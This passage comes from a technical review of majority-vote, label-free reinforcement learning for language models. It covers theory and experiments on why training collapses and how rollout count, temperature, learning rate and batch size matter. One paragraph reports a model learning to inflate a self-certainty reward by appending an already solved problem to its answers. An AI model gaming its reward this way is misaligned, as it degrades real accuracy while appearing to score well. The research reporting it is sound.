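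If half the problems start at log-odds +a and the other half at −a, their pushes on v cancel at first, and ⟨F⟩ is zero. But votes are noisy, and chance will soon shift all the log-odds slightly in one direction. Suppose a is 0.5, which is a 62 per cent probability for the preferred answer, and the shift is 0.1 towards +. The problems that prefer + are now at 0.6 and push towards + with a strength of 0.067. The problems that prefer − are at −0.4 and push towards − with a strength of 0.047. The average push is about 0.01 towards +, which makes the shift larger.

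For a small shift w, the rule is

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\lambda^2 F'(a)\,w$$

where F′ is the slope of F. The slope is positive for log-odds between −1.317 and 1.317, which matches the 79 per cent limit described earlier. Ding calls this range the unstable window.

The shared shift grows exponentially while the problems are inside the window. As each problem sharpens, its value of a grows at the rate (η/N)F(a), and the problem leaves the window once a passes 1.317. Doubling the number of problems doubles the time they spend in the window but doesn't change the growth rate of the shift.

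### The critical number of problems

Dividing the growth rate of the shift by the rate of sharpening removes time from the problem. Integrating from the starting confidence a to the edge of the window then gives the total growth. By the time the problems leave the window, the shift has multiplied by e^Λ, where

$$\Lambda = \lambda^2 N \ln\frac{F^*}{F(a)}$$

and F* ≈ 0.096 is the value of F at the edge. The run collapses if the shift has by then become large enough to overturn the problems that prefer the other answer. This happens at some critical value Λ_c, which depends on how large the chance imbalance was to begin with. Solving for N gives the critical number of problems:

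$$N_c = \frac{\Lambda_c}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

Ding found Λ_c ≈ 2.6 in simulations, which means the initial imbalance has to grow about 13-fold. With λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, F(a) is 0.0576, so F*/F(a) is 1.67 and its logarithm is 0.514. The critical number is 2.6/(0.01 × 0.514) ≈ 506. In the simulation with these settings, half the runs collapsed at N ≈ 536.

One such match proves little, because Λ_c was fitted to simulations of this kind. The same constant also roughly holds when the other quantities change, which is a better test. When Ding reduced the coupling λ from 0.28 to 0.035, the critical number rose from 60 to 5,750, close to the predicted inverse-square relationship. Across twelve series of runs with different couplings and starting confidences, the fitted Λ_c stayed between 2.1 and 3.6. Using GRPO instead of the plain policy gradient hardly changed the critical number (548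 instead of 536), and batch size had a small effect.

These simulations include sampling noise, and the majority answer starts out correct on 80 per cent of the problems. Below the critical number, accuracy stays at about 80 per cent while the model becomes more confident. Above it, the reward reaches 0.999 and accuracy falls to 50 per cent, because every problem ends with the same answer. Close to the critical number, runs with identical settings can end in either outcome.

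When the model started out confident enough that every problem was outside the unstable window, its answers did not change in any run, even with 16,384 problems. When 30 per cent of the problems were uncertain, with log-odds of 0.3, and the rest were at 2.0, runs still collapsed, but only above about 14,700 problems.

The equations also imply that adding problems to an already large set should neither hasten nor delay the decline, measured in steps. In a set far larger than N_c, the problems barely sharpen before the shared shift takes over, so the shift grows at a constant rate. With the settings above and Ding's usual step size of 4, it grows by a factor of e about every 260 steps, whether the set has 10,000 problems or 100,000. This would fit the main run of Shafayat and colleagues, where accuracy peaked before the model had finished its first pass, so the unused problems could not have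 affected the peak. Ding tested whether runs collapse, not when, so the prediction about timing is still open.

### Removing the shared direction

If a shared direction causes collapse, a network without one should not collapse. Ding tested this on the small digit-comparing Transformers described earlier, which answer + if the first three digits have the larger sum and − otherwise. Ding first trained the networks briefly with correct labels, until they were right on 82 to 92 per cent of new inputs, and then trained them with only majority votes as labels, on sets of 16 to 2,048 problems.

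Ding removed the shared direction by running the network twice on each input, once as given and once with its two halves swapped, and using the difference between the outputs. Any change that adds the same amount to both outputs cancels. This suits the task because swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer. Ding then put a shared direction back as a single adjustable number that raises or lowers the log-odds on every input.

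| Network | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| Standard | 190 of 252 |
| Shared direction removed | 0 of 168 |
| Weak shared direction added back | 132 of 168 |
| Stronger shared direction added back | 335 of 336 |

The zero in the second row is largely due to the network's design. A network that must reverse its answer whenever the halves are swapped can't give the same answer to every input, so the design nearly rules out this kind of collapse. Adding the shared direction back is more informative, because the network could have ignored the extra number or used it to improve its answers. Instead, in nearly every run with the stronger version, it learned to give the same answer to almost everything.

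The standard network also reproduced the effect of dataset size. In one version, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more.

A second experiment shows that preventing this kind of collapse isn't enough. Ding gave the standard network a bonus for keeping a balanced mix of + and − answers across each batch. In the simulations with a single shared direction, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and kept accuracy at about 78 per cent. In the Transformer, seven of eight runs without the bonus collapsed to giving one answer to everything, and none of the 24 runs with a bonus weight of 0.5 or more did. Accuracy still fell to about chance with the bonus.

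The network had other shared directions, which changed the answers to many problems at once without changing the balance between + and −. When the strongest direction was constrained, another became dominant. The network became confident in a rule that split the inputs evenly between + and − but was unrelated to their sums. No simple feature of the input matched this rule more than 58 per cent of the time. A language model could likewise lose accuracy while giving varied answers, so a check for one repeated answer would miss some failures.

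### When more problems do no harm

Training on one problem can also help stabilise others. If sharpening the answer to one problem makes the model more confident in its current answers to the rest, all the problems leave the unstable window sooner. Ding calls this a protective coupling. In the single-problem experiments of He and colleagues, sharpening one answer also sharpened others, which suggests that language models have this coupling too.

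Ding describes a network by three numbers. The shared coupling k_u measures how far training on one problem moves the others towards the same answer. The protective coupling k_s measures how far it moves each of them towards the answer it already prefers. The rest, k_d′, affects only the problem itself. The total growth of a shared shift is then

$$\Lambda = \ln\!\left[\frac{F^*}{F(a)}\right]\frac{N k_u}{k_d' + N k_s}$$

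Without protection, Λ increases in proportion to N, but with protection it levels off at ln[F*/F(a)] × k_u/k_s as N grows. If that limit is below Λ_c, no amount of data causes collapse. For a starting confidence of 0.5, this requires the protective coupling to be only about a fifth as strong as the shared one (0.514/2.6).

For simulations with λ = 0.1, the predicted cut-off was a protective strength of 0.044, measured on the same scale as λ. The results roughly matched this prediction. With 32,768 problems, 44 per cent of runs collapsed at a strength of 0.04, while none collapsed at 0.05 or above with any number of problems tested.

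One version of the Transformer, with a weak shared direction added back, began with the two couplings about equally strong. That should have made it safe at any size, but 22 of its 42 runs collapsed. This is probably because the couplings change as the network learns, so a model that starts out well protected may not stay protected. In one run of this version, the protective coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 during the first pass, while the shared one only halved.

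### From the toy model to a language model

It is a coincidence that the critical number of problems in Ding's simulation, 536, is close to the threshold between 128 and 512 that He and colleagues found. Ding chose λ = 0.1 for convenience and could have obtained almost any threshold with another value. Nobody has measured λ in a language model, so the theory explains why a threshold might exist but not why it should be a few hundred problems.

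*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* has the closest existing measurement. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along one problem's gradient changed the output on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another problem's gradient did. In Ding's simulation with λ = 0.1, the corresponding ratio is about 100. Problems are therefore much more strongly coupled in the language model than in the simulation. But the measurement counts any change in the output, so it doesn't separate coupling that pushes problems towards one common answer from protective coupling, which has the opposite effect.

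The same paper found that majority-vote errors build up slowly, which hints that they share a direction. Between pairs of steps early in training, these errors had an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for updates from an answer key. The 0.030 is small, but a shared shift that grows exponentially would also be small at first. The measurements stop at step 11, too early to tell whether this one grows.

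Other simplifications could change the numbers. The main theory assumes each problem has two possible answers. Ding extended it to as many as six, with similar results, but the answer to a DAPO problem can be any integer. The main simulations also use plain gradient descent, while Shafayat and colleagues used an optimiser closely related to Adam, which rescales the update to each parameter. With Adam, the critical number was about nine times as large.

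More importantly for the timing of the peak, accuracy in the simulations never rises. It starts at 80 per cent and either stays there or falls, so the theory covers only the decline. In a real run, the timing of the peak must also depend on how quickly the model gains accuracy early on from sharpening, better formatting and whatever it learns across problems. As a next experiment, Ding suggests measuring the starting confidence and the couplings in a small pretrained language model and checking whether they predict the threshold that He and colleagues found.

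## How many answers are sampled for each vote

The rollout count is the number of solutions the model samples for each problem at each training step. A larger count gives a better estimate of the model's preferred answer, but it also affects the update, which is usually computed from the same solutions. In the main experiment on a large training set, models that sampled 32 solutions per problem collapsed sooner than models that sampled eight.

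Some methods use more solutions for the vote than for training. Zuo and colleagues vote with 64 solutions and train on 32 of them. *SelectTTRL* (2026), which presents a method for choosing which test questions to train on, calls this the vote-then-sample protocol. Training on fewer solutions saves computation, but the smaller group may not contain the winning answer. If three of 32 solutions share the winning answer and the program trains on a random eight, it leaves out all three about 41 per cent of the time. Every reward is then 0, and the problem contributes no update.

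### What more votes can correct

A vote can be wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong, or because an unlucky sample lets a less probable answer win. Wang and colleagues derive how each kind of error depends on the number of votes, m, for problems with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that one solution is correct, and let V be the probability that the vote picks the less probable answer. The probability of a wrong vote is then

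$$U = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } \rho > \tfrac12 \\ 1 - V & \text{if } \rho < \tfrac12 \end{cases} \qquad\text{with}\qquad V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

V shrinks exponentially as m grows. Sampling more answers makes errors rarer when the model prefers the correct answer, but almost certain when it prefers a wrong one.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem with probability 0.4 and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The wrong answer wins about 73 per cent of the time with nine votes and about 88 per cent with 33. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6, it wins at those same rates. The effect on a whole training set depends on the mix of problems. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 on 60 per cent of the problems and 0.4 on the rest, going from nine to 33 votes raises label accuracy from 54.7 to 57.6 per cent, and no number of votes can raise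 it above 60 per cent. If the proportions are reversed, label accuracy falls from 45.3 to 42.4 per cent.

When the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, sampling error helps because it occasionally leads to the correct answer being rewarded. Hwang and colleagues found that a lucky streak can even put the runner-up permanently ahead, which is an improvement if the runner-up is correct. Sampling more answers for each vote makes this less likely.

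Most mathematics problems have more than two possible answers, so an unlucky vote on a wrong-majority problem may pick a different wrong answer, and sampling error helps less often than it would with two. The vote can also converge slowly on the most probable answer, because the speed depends on the gap between the leading answers. If the top answer has 17 per cent of the probability and the runner-up 12 per cent, the runner-up still gets more votes about one time in five when the model samples 64 solutions.

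Agreement varies widely between problems. When Wang and colleagues drew 32 solutions to each of the 83 AMC problems from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, some groups were nearly unanimous and others were badly split. *RESTRAIN* (2025) compared agreement with correctness on DAPO, using a Qwen3-4B-Base model already trained for 510 steps with the paper's label-free method. The chance that the majority answer was right fell almost linearly as its vote count fell. When the majority answer's share is small, drawing more samples would measure that share more precisely but wouldn't increase it.

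Without an answer key, one can estimate how unstable the votes are. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracks the flip rate, the fraction of recent steps at which a problem's majority answer changed. A high flip rate suggests that too few answers were sampled or that the leading answers are too close in votes, although the majority answer can also change because the model has learned something. A majority answer with a low flip rate can still be wrong.

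Even a vote over many solutions ignores most of the information in the sample. If 30 of 64 solutions give one answer and 20 give another, the second answer gets the same zero reward as one that appeared once. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this objection and supports it with a theorem that the vote-based reward can't carry more information about correctness than the solution itself does. This bound holds for any reward, including one from an answer key, because the solution determines whether it is correct, and the theorem doesn't measure how much information voting loses.

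### What a larger group does to the update

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, worked out what GRPO does with a majority vote. If a share v of the solutions have the winning answer, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{winning}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad A_{\text{other}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

When all but one of N solutions agree, the one that differs has an advantage of −√(N − 1). With eight solutions, its advantage is about −2.6 and each majority solution's is +0.38. With 32, these values are −5.6 and +0.18. Chen and colleagues argue that as agreement grows, the advantage of majority answers shrinks to zero while the penalty for minority answers grows without limit, which eliminates minority answers.

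The penalty per solution grows, but the problem's total weight in the update does not. GRPO averages over the group, so a lone dissenting solution contributes √(N − 1)/N, which is 0.33 with eight solutions and 0.17 with 32. The majority's small rewards add up to the same amount. For any given v, the combined weight on each side is √(v(1 − v)), which doesn't depend on N and approaches zero as the vote becomes unanimous.

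A larger group still sharpens the model faster, but for a different reason. Ding gives an exact formula, for any number of samples, for the average update to a problem with two possible answers. The last two columns of the table apply this formula to GRPO and show the average change in the log-odds of the more probable answer for a step size of 1.

| Solutions per problem | Lone dissenter's advantage | Average push if the leading answer has 60% | Average push if it has 95% |
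|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.73 | 0.083 | 0.074 |
| 8 | −2.65 | 0.175 | 0.117 |
| 16 | −3.87 | 0.264 | 0.155 |
| 32 | −5.57 | 0.354 | 0.187 |

When the model gives its leading answer 60 per cent of the time, sampling 32 solutions instead of eight doubles the average push towards that answer. With eight, the other answer wins the vote more often, and those updates cancel some of the progress. When the model gives its leading answer 95 per cent of the time, the push grows by more than half, because a unanimous group produces no update and larger groups are unanimous less often. Eight solutions all agree 66 per cent of the time, while 32 all agree only 19 per cent of the time.

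A larger group is also more likely to include rare answers. An answer with a probability of 2 per cent has a 15 per cent chance of appearing at least once among eight solutions, and a 48 per cent chance among 32. Whenever it appears but is not the majority answer, GRPO makes it less likely.

Chen and colleagues found that when Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on majority votes, the average number of different answers per problem quickly fell to about one. Their method kept that number high. It sends the majority answer to Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and rewards the answer only if Lean verifies a proof. Otherwise it penalises the majority, and a single differing solution among eight gets an advantage of about +2.6 instead of the −2.6 it would get under majority voting. Every run sampled eight solutions per problem, so the experiments support their account of lost diversity but don't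 test whether larger groups lose it faster.

Only algorithms that divide by the standard deviation give the lone dissenter such a large penalty. Under RLOO, which Shafayat and colleagues used, the dissenter's advantage is −1 for any group size. A problem with one dissenter among 32 solutions therefore affects the model less than a fifth as strongly under RLOO as under GRPO.

### Experiments with different rollout counts

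He and colleagues varied the rollout count while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, with 64 problems per step and everything else at their default settings. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem and within 220 steps with 16. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for the whole pass, about 272 steps. Four solutions did about as well as eight on some measures, but He and colleagues recommend eight because the vote is more reliable.

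They explain the result with the sharpening theorem, arguing that a larger vote makes the majority more confident and so speeds up sharpening. But the theorem's growth factor, e^(1/β), doesn't depend on the number of solutions. The average push in the table explains the result better because it grows with group size.

Their runs with other rewards also suggest that the earlier collapse comes from the update rather than the accuracy of the vote. Training with the two entropy rewards and the probability reward, which involve no vote, also collapsed earlier with 16 or more solutions. Larger groups still make those updates less noisy, so successive steps push more consistently in the same direction. With self-certainty, training neither collapsed nor improved the model much at any rollout count.

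Two other studies found that larger groups help.

| Study | Training problems | Solutions per vote | What stayed fixed | Effect of more solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 17,398 (DAPO) | 4 to 32 | Learning rate, problems per step | Earlier collapse |
| Wang and colleagues | 83 (AMC) | 16 to 64 | Learning rate, probably pairs per update | Steadier improvement |
| Ding | Simulated, varying number | 3 to 16 | Approximate peak speed of sharpening | More problems needed for collapse |

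Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with 16, 32 and 64 solutions per vote. With more solutions, both label accuracy and the model's accuracy fluctuated less during training. They used online DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of solutions and makes the one with the winning answer more likely relative to the other. Their standard setting builds eight pairs per problem, however many solutions the model samples. If they kept that setting, a larger vote improved the label without adding training pairs.

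In Ding's simulations with GRPO, the number of problems at which half the runs collapsed rose from 548 with three samples per vote to 793 with five, 876 with eight and 1,557 with 16. Larger votes narrow the range of confidence in which a shared push can grow, lowering its upper limit from 79 per cent with three samples to 73 per cent with 16. Problems leave this range sooner, so the push has less time to build up. Larger votes also produce less of the random imbalance that starts the push.

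### Why the results differ

Dataset size explains part of the disagreement. He and colleagues found that the same model was stable on 128 problems and collapsed on 512. AMC has 83 problems, so training on it would probably have been stable at any rollout count, and the only benefit of more rollouts would be steadier votes. DAPO has more than 17,000 problems, so nearly tripling the critical number, as in Ding's simulations, would still leave it far too low to prevent collapse.

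Training speed explains another part of the difference. Ding adjusted the step size so that problems sharpened at a similar peak speed for every group size. He et al. kept the learning rate the same, so their larger groups probably sharpened faster. In Ding's theory, a larger step size speeds up the sharpening of each problem and the growth of the shared push equally, so it affects when a run collapses but has little effect on whether it does. A larger group could make collapse less likely on a medium-sized training set and still make it happen sooner on a very large one.

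If the time to collapse were inversely proportional to the average push in the table's 60 per cent column, a model that collapsed at step 180 with 32 solutions would collapse at about step 240 with 16 and step 365 with eight. The results on DAPO are close to this, with the 16-solution run collapsing within 220 steps and the eight-solution run ending at about step 272. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because real problems start at many levels of confidence and an optimiser such as Adam rescales the updates. Eight solutions per problem did not prevent collapse in the longer dataset-size experiments, where models trained on large sets collapsed within 600 steps.

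Computation per step matters too, because sampling 32 solutions takes about four times as much as sampling eight. By the end of its pass, the eight-solution run had generated about 139,000 solutions. The 16-solution run reached that number at around step 136 and the 32-solution run at around step 68, and neither is known to have collapsed by then. If the 32-solution run collapsed near step 180 and the 16-solution run near step 220, they lasted for about 369,000 and 225,000 solutions respectively, so the larger group lasted longer by this measure. The experiment shows that small groups last for more steps, but not that they last longer for the same number of sampled solutions.

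The choice of algorithm may also matter. Shafayat and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem on DAPO, and their model's accuracy didn't peak until step 400 to 600. He and colleagues' 32-solution run collapsed in less than half as many steps. The difference could be partly because Shafayat and colleagues used RLOO, which pushes the model less on near-unanimous problems, but they also used a larger model, a quarter as many problems per step and a small KL penalty.

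Small differences between single runs may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary majority voting with a variant that rewards the majority answer whether or not Lean verifies it. By their formula, the two rewards are identical. Yet Qwen2.5-7B ended at 38.7 per cent on AMC with ordinary voting and 14.8 per cent with the variant, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended at 29.8 and 9.6 per cent. They attribute the variant's lower scores to rewarding unverified answers, but ordinary majority voting does that too. Unless something else differed between the runs, chance can decide whether a model has collapsed by the end of training. The gap of about 40 steps between 16 and 32 solutions is therefore weak evidence, although the earlier collapse of larger groups under several rewards is harder to attribute to chance.

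The effect of larger groups on the peak step is less certain than their effect on collapse. If larger groups only speed up the whole process, accuracy should peak sooner but just as high. If they also make the votes more accurate, the peak could be higher. One could separate these effects by training on a large set with votes of 8, 32 and 128 solutions while always using the same eight for the update.

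### Sampling temperature

The sampling temperature also affects the vote and the update. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities, and lower temperatures make it choose the most likely tokens more often.

When an answer is chosen in a single draw, lowering the temperature has a similar effect to adding votes. Suppose one of two answers has a probability of 60 per cent at a temperature of 1. Its probability is about 66 per cent at 0.6 and 58 per cent at 1.2. With nine votes, it wins 85 per cent of the time at 0.6, 73 per cent at 1 and 70 per cent at 1.2. The lower temperature makes the vote more consistent, but it can't turn a wrong majority into a right one. In a long solution, the temperature affects every token, so it can also change which final answer is most common.

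For majority votes, He and colleagues preferred a temperature of 1.0, which gave steady early gains and a later decline. A temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer but lowered the peak, while label accuracy was unstable at 0.6 and 0.8. The temperature that delays collapse the most therefore doesn't necessarily give the best model.

The best temperature depends on the reward. With the two entropy rewards and the probability reward, a temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse considerably, and the model's confidence matched correctness more closely than at lower temperatures. With self-certainty, a temperature of 1.2 kept the model's output so random that it never settled, and both label accuracy and benchmark scores were lower than at 1.0.

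The instability at low temperatures may not occur with other models or small training sets. Zuo and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 for most of their models, and at 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models and models already trained to write long reasoning. Wang and colleagues used 0.8 throughout, and majority-vote training still improved all five of their models on AMC and MATH-500.

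## Learning rate and the size of each update

The learning rate, η, sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Theory predicts that lowering it in a run that collapses too soon will delay the peak but not raise it, as long as updates are small. Few controlled experiments seem to have tested this with self-generated rewards. The closest evidence, from training with a flawed answer checker, suggests that the prediction fails at high learning rates.

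### Why a lower rate only stretches time

In Ding's sharpening equation, the average change in a problem's log-odds z at each step k is the learning rate times the drift F(z). Measuring progress by τ, the learning rate times the number of steps, removes the learning rate from the equation:

$$\frac{dz}{dk} = \eta F(z) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{dz}{d\tau} = F(z), \qquad \tau = \eta k$$

If accuracy peaks when the learning rate η times the number of steps k reaches some value τ*, the peak comes at step k* = τ*/η. Halving the learning rate then doubles the number of steps to the peak without changing the peak accuracy.

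This holds whatever the shape of F and whether or not problems are treated in isolation, because the learning rate speeds up the shared push in Ding's many-problem model by the same factor. A lower rate therefore slows the early gain and the later decline equally.

The two-group example of sharpening peaked at 68.6 per cent when τ was 19.5. That is step 390 with a learning rate of 0.05, step 780 with 0.025, and step 1,950 with 0.01. If all the runs are stopped at step 1,000, the run at 0.05 has fallen to 60.5 per cent, while the run at 0.01 is at 64.2 per cent and still rising. The lower rate looks better and more stable, although both runs have the same peak accuracy.

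A fair comparison should therefore continue each run until accuracy declines, then compare the runs' best accuracies. If the learning rate changes during a run, τ is the sum of the rates over all steps, so a schedule that decays to zero may end a run before accuracy peaks. A lower rate still makes it easier to save a good checkpoint, because accuracy stays near its peak for more steps, but each extra step requires as much sampling as any other.

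The argument treats training as continuous, which is accurate only for small steps. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tested this approximation in a simple decision problem with exact gradients and a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers. At a learning rate of 0.4, the probabilities differed from the continuous prediction by around 0.01, and the gap shrank at lower rates.

### What breaks the argument

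Smaller steps slow training, but they also reduce the effect of sampling noise, because unlucky votes are less likely to displace the answer that led at the start. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, the runner-up won 30 per cent of runs, and their formula implies that halving the step size would cut this to about 23 per cent. That would raise peak accuracy if the initial leaders were mostly right and lower it if they were mostly wrong.

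Clipping limits how far the model can move on one batch of solutions. GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. With a typical clipping limit of 0.2, the objective stops raising the probability of a token in a rewarded solution once this ratio exceeds 1.2. Doubling the learning rate therefore less than doubles how far the model moves when clipping takes effect. Clipping has no effect if training makes only one update per batch, because every ratio is 1 at the first update.

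Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. When votes become nearly unanimous and the gradients shrink, this division keeps the updates from shrinking as much. Adam's averages also cover a fixed number of steps, even when the learning rate falls.

Stale samples, which an older version of the model generated, are another complication. They matter most when the program makes many updates from one batch.

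### The learning rates that researchers have tried

In the main hyperparameter study, He and colleagues varied temperature, mini-batch size, the KL penalty and rollout count, but held the learning rate at 10⁻⁶. The study therefore can't show how the learning rate affects when accuracy peaks, and its finding that nearly all settings eventually lead to collapse covers only one learning rate. Shafayat and colleagues used the same rate in their main run.

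*Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, which trained models on self-certainty, used several learning rates but changed other settings at the same time. The table also includes a controlled sweep with a flawed answer checker, introduced below.

| Model | Reward | Learning rate | Changed at the same time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Majority vote | 10⁻⁶ | Rate not varied | Collapse around step 1,000 with the most stable settings |
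| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Rate not varied | Accuracy stays near its peak for two passes, about 117 steps |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on code | Self-certainty | 10⁻⁵ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Dataset, KL penalty, rollout count | Code accuracy improves in a 50-step run |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 14B | Self-certainty | 3 × 10⁻⁵, then 10⁻⁶ | Prompt, rollout count | Collapse from the start, then smooth training |
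| Transformer with 101,706 parameters | Flawed answer checker | 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻² | Nothing | Final share of wrong answers depends on the rate |

A lower learning rate may not explain the improvement in the larger Qwen models. At the original settings, they solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one, and training made this worse. The researchers cut the learning rate thirtyfold, simplified the prompt and raised the rollout count from 7 to 16. The 7-billion-parameter model then improved from 63.6 to 75.0 per cent on MATH-500. But this model had gone on to unrelated problems even before training, so the simpler prompt may have been what helped. The researchers describe the new settings as a first, untuned attempt.

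Even if the learning rate was responsible, the result wouldn't show that it prevented collapse rather than only delaying it. Under the time-stretching argument, a collapse at step 10 would move to step 300 at one-thirtieth of the learning rate. One pass through the 7,500 training problems, at 128 problems per step, would end well before that, after about 59 steps.

Results for the same reward also vary too much between studies to show the effect of the learning rate. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with self-certainty as the reward, and the model's validation accuracy fell from 73.4 per cent to zero between steps 30 and 80. The study by He and colleagues found no such collapse in a pass of about 272 steps, but it used the base version of the model and different training problems.

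### A sweep with a flawed answer checker

The clearest evidence that the learning rate can affect more than when accuracy peaks comes from *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026). It trained a tiny Transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a program that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. In one version, the accepted wrong answer was the same for every problem. Although the reward came from this program instead of the model's own votes, both kinds of reward can encourage the model to give one answer to everything.

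Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13 per cent of the probability that the model gave to accepted answers. After 400 Adam steps at a learning rate of 10⁻³, this share rose by an average of 3 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. At 3 × 10⁻³, it rose by 60 points and increased in all ten runs.

These runs used exact gradients, so sampling noise, clipping and stale samples can't explain the difference. The higher rate got more total training in 400 steps, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the reward at the lower rate was already within 0.001 of its best value. That leaves Adam and the size of the steps, which the experiment doesn't separate.

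When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, final accuracy also fell at high learning rates, from 93.0 per cent at 3 × 10⁻³ to 27.5 per cent at 10⁻². Drift also varied with the learning rate in a related control without shared parameters, where problems would not share errors. Some of the effect must therefore arise within individual problems.

The learning rate also changed how much shared errors mattered. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to the checker that removed equal numbers of errors. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, removing the wrong answer shared by all the problems gave 8 points more accuracy than removing scattered wrong answers. At 3 × 10⁻³, the difference was 38 points.

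If language models behave similarly under majority voting, lowering a very high learning rate could raise peak accuracy, while lowering an already small one would mostly delay the peak. The experiment doesn't test this directly because it measured accuracy at the end of training. Its specific learning rates also don't carry over to a model tens of thousands of times larger.

### Many updates from one batch

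Majority-vote training collapsed within 20 steps when He and colleagues split each batch of 64 problems into mini-batches of one and updated the model after each. Training was more stable with mini-batches of 16 or 32, and most stable with a single update from all 64 problems.

They blame stale rewards. Suppose model θ₀ writes solutions to all 64 problems, and the program takes its votes. The updates then proceed as follows:

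1. The first update uses problem 1 and turns θ₀ into θ₁. The rewards are fresh, because θ₀ wrote the solutions.
2. The second update changes θ₁, but uses solutions and votes from θ₀.
3. By the last update, the program is changing θ₆₃ with votes that are 63 updates old.

Suppose θ₀ answered problem 64 with 9 three times and 8 twice. The first 63 updates may have changed the model enough that it now answers 8 more often than 9. A new vote would then reward 8, but training still rewards 9 because it uses the old vote. GRPO's probability ratio doesn't fix this, because it adjusts for how likely the current model is to write each solution but doesn't change the reward.

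Stale rewards can also keep reinforcing an answer strongly when fresh ones would not. If three of eight old solutions gave the winning answer, each of those three has a GRPO advantage of +1.29. If the current model gives that answer 90 per cent of the time, fresh solutions that reach it would typically have an advantage of about +0.33.

Smaller mini-batches also change how far the model moves per step, not just the age of the rewards. Dividing the batch into 64 pieces means 64 updates per step, all at the same learning rate. With plain gradient descent, where each update averages the gradients in its piece, the model moves about 64 times as far per step. With Adam, it would move between 8 and 64 times as far, because a gradient from one problem is up to eight times noisier than an average over 64, and Adam scales down the consistent part of the gradient accordingly.

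Twenty steps with mini-batches of one could therefore be equivalent to anything from 160 to 1,280 ordinary steps. In the dataset-size experiments, models trained on large sets collapsed within 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the extra updates might explain much of the faster collapse even if staleness had no effect. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the 64 updates and lowering the learning rate until together they move the model as far as a single update does.

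Self-certainty fits neither explanation well. Small mini-batches made collapse happen earlier with the two entropy rewards and the probability reward, but mini-batch size barely affected self-certainty, even though small mini-batches made its rewards just as old and its updates just as numerous.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* provides a cleaner test of outdated rewards by comparing training on self-certainty scores from the current model with training on scores from a fixed copy of the base model. With the fixed copy, the model learned to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to its answer. Around update 100, its solutions became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training with current scores stayed stable. An outdated reward can cause collapse even when the number of updates is the same, though a score from the base model is much older than any reward in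 a 64-problem batch.

### How many problems go into each update

Increasing the batch size without splitting the batch makes each update less noisy. In Ding's model, a larger batch doesn't change the average update, so it should have only a small effect on whether training collapses.

The shared push that causes collapse has to start from some chance imbalance. With B problems per batch, each step adds random noise of size ηλ²σ/√B to the shared shift, where λ is the strength of the shared direction and σ measures the noise from one problem. The shift takes about 1/(ηλ²F′) steps to grow by a factor of e, where F′ is the slope of the drift. The noise accumulated over that time gives an initial imbalance δ of

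$$\delta^2 \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda^2F'}\cdot\frac{\eta^2\lambda^4\sigma^2}{B} = \frac{\eta\,\lambda^2\sigma^2}{B\,F'}$$

The critical number of problems depends on ln(1/δ), and δ depends on η/B. The critical number should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the batch size, and raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size should cancel this growth.

Ding tested both predictions in simulations. At a fixed learning rate, increasing the batch from 8 to 128 problems raised the critical number from 355 to 765. The increase was logarithmic, as predicted, though the slope was about 1.5 times the rough estimate. When the learning rate rose with the batch size, the two effects roughly cancelled, and the critical number stayed between 521 and 572. This failed at 512 problems per batch, where the learning rate was so high that the small-step approximation broke down and every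 run collapsed.

Comparing the two series also isolates the effect of the learning rate. With eight problems per batch and the same total training as measured by τ, lowering the learning rate from 4 to 1 raised the critical number from 355 to between 521 and 572. For training sets with sizes between the two critical numbers, a lower learning rate can prevent collapse instead of just delaying it.

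The theory also suggests how to compare runs with different batch sizes. With plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, training should progress at the same speed per step regardless of batch size. If the learning rate rises in proportion to the batch size, training should progress at the same speed per problem. With Adam, a larger batch can speed up progress per step even at a fixed learning rate, because a less noisy gradient produces more consistent updates.

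This could help explain why a full pass through DAPO can be safe in one study and go past the peak in another. He and colleagues' 272-step pass, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, covered more problems than the 400 to 600 steps Shafayat and colleagues' model took to peak, but less distance by this measure. The studies used different models and algorithms, so the comparison only shows that the number of problems seen may be a poor measure of progress.

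## KL penalties and other ways of holding the model back

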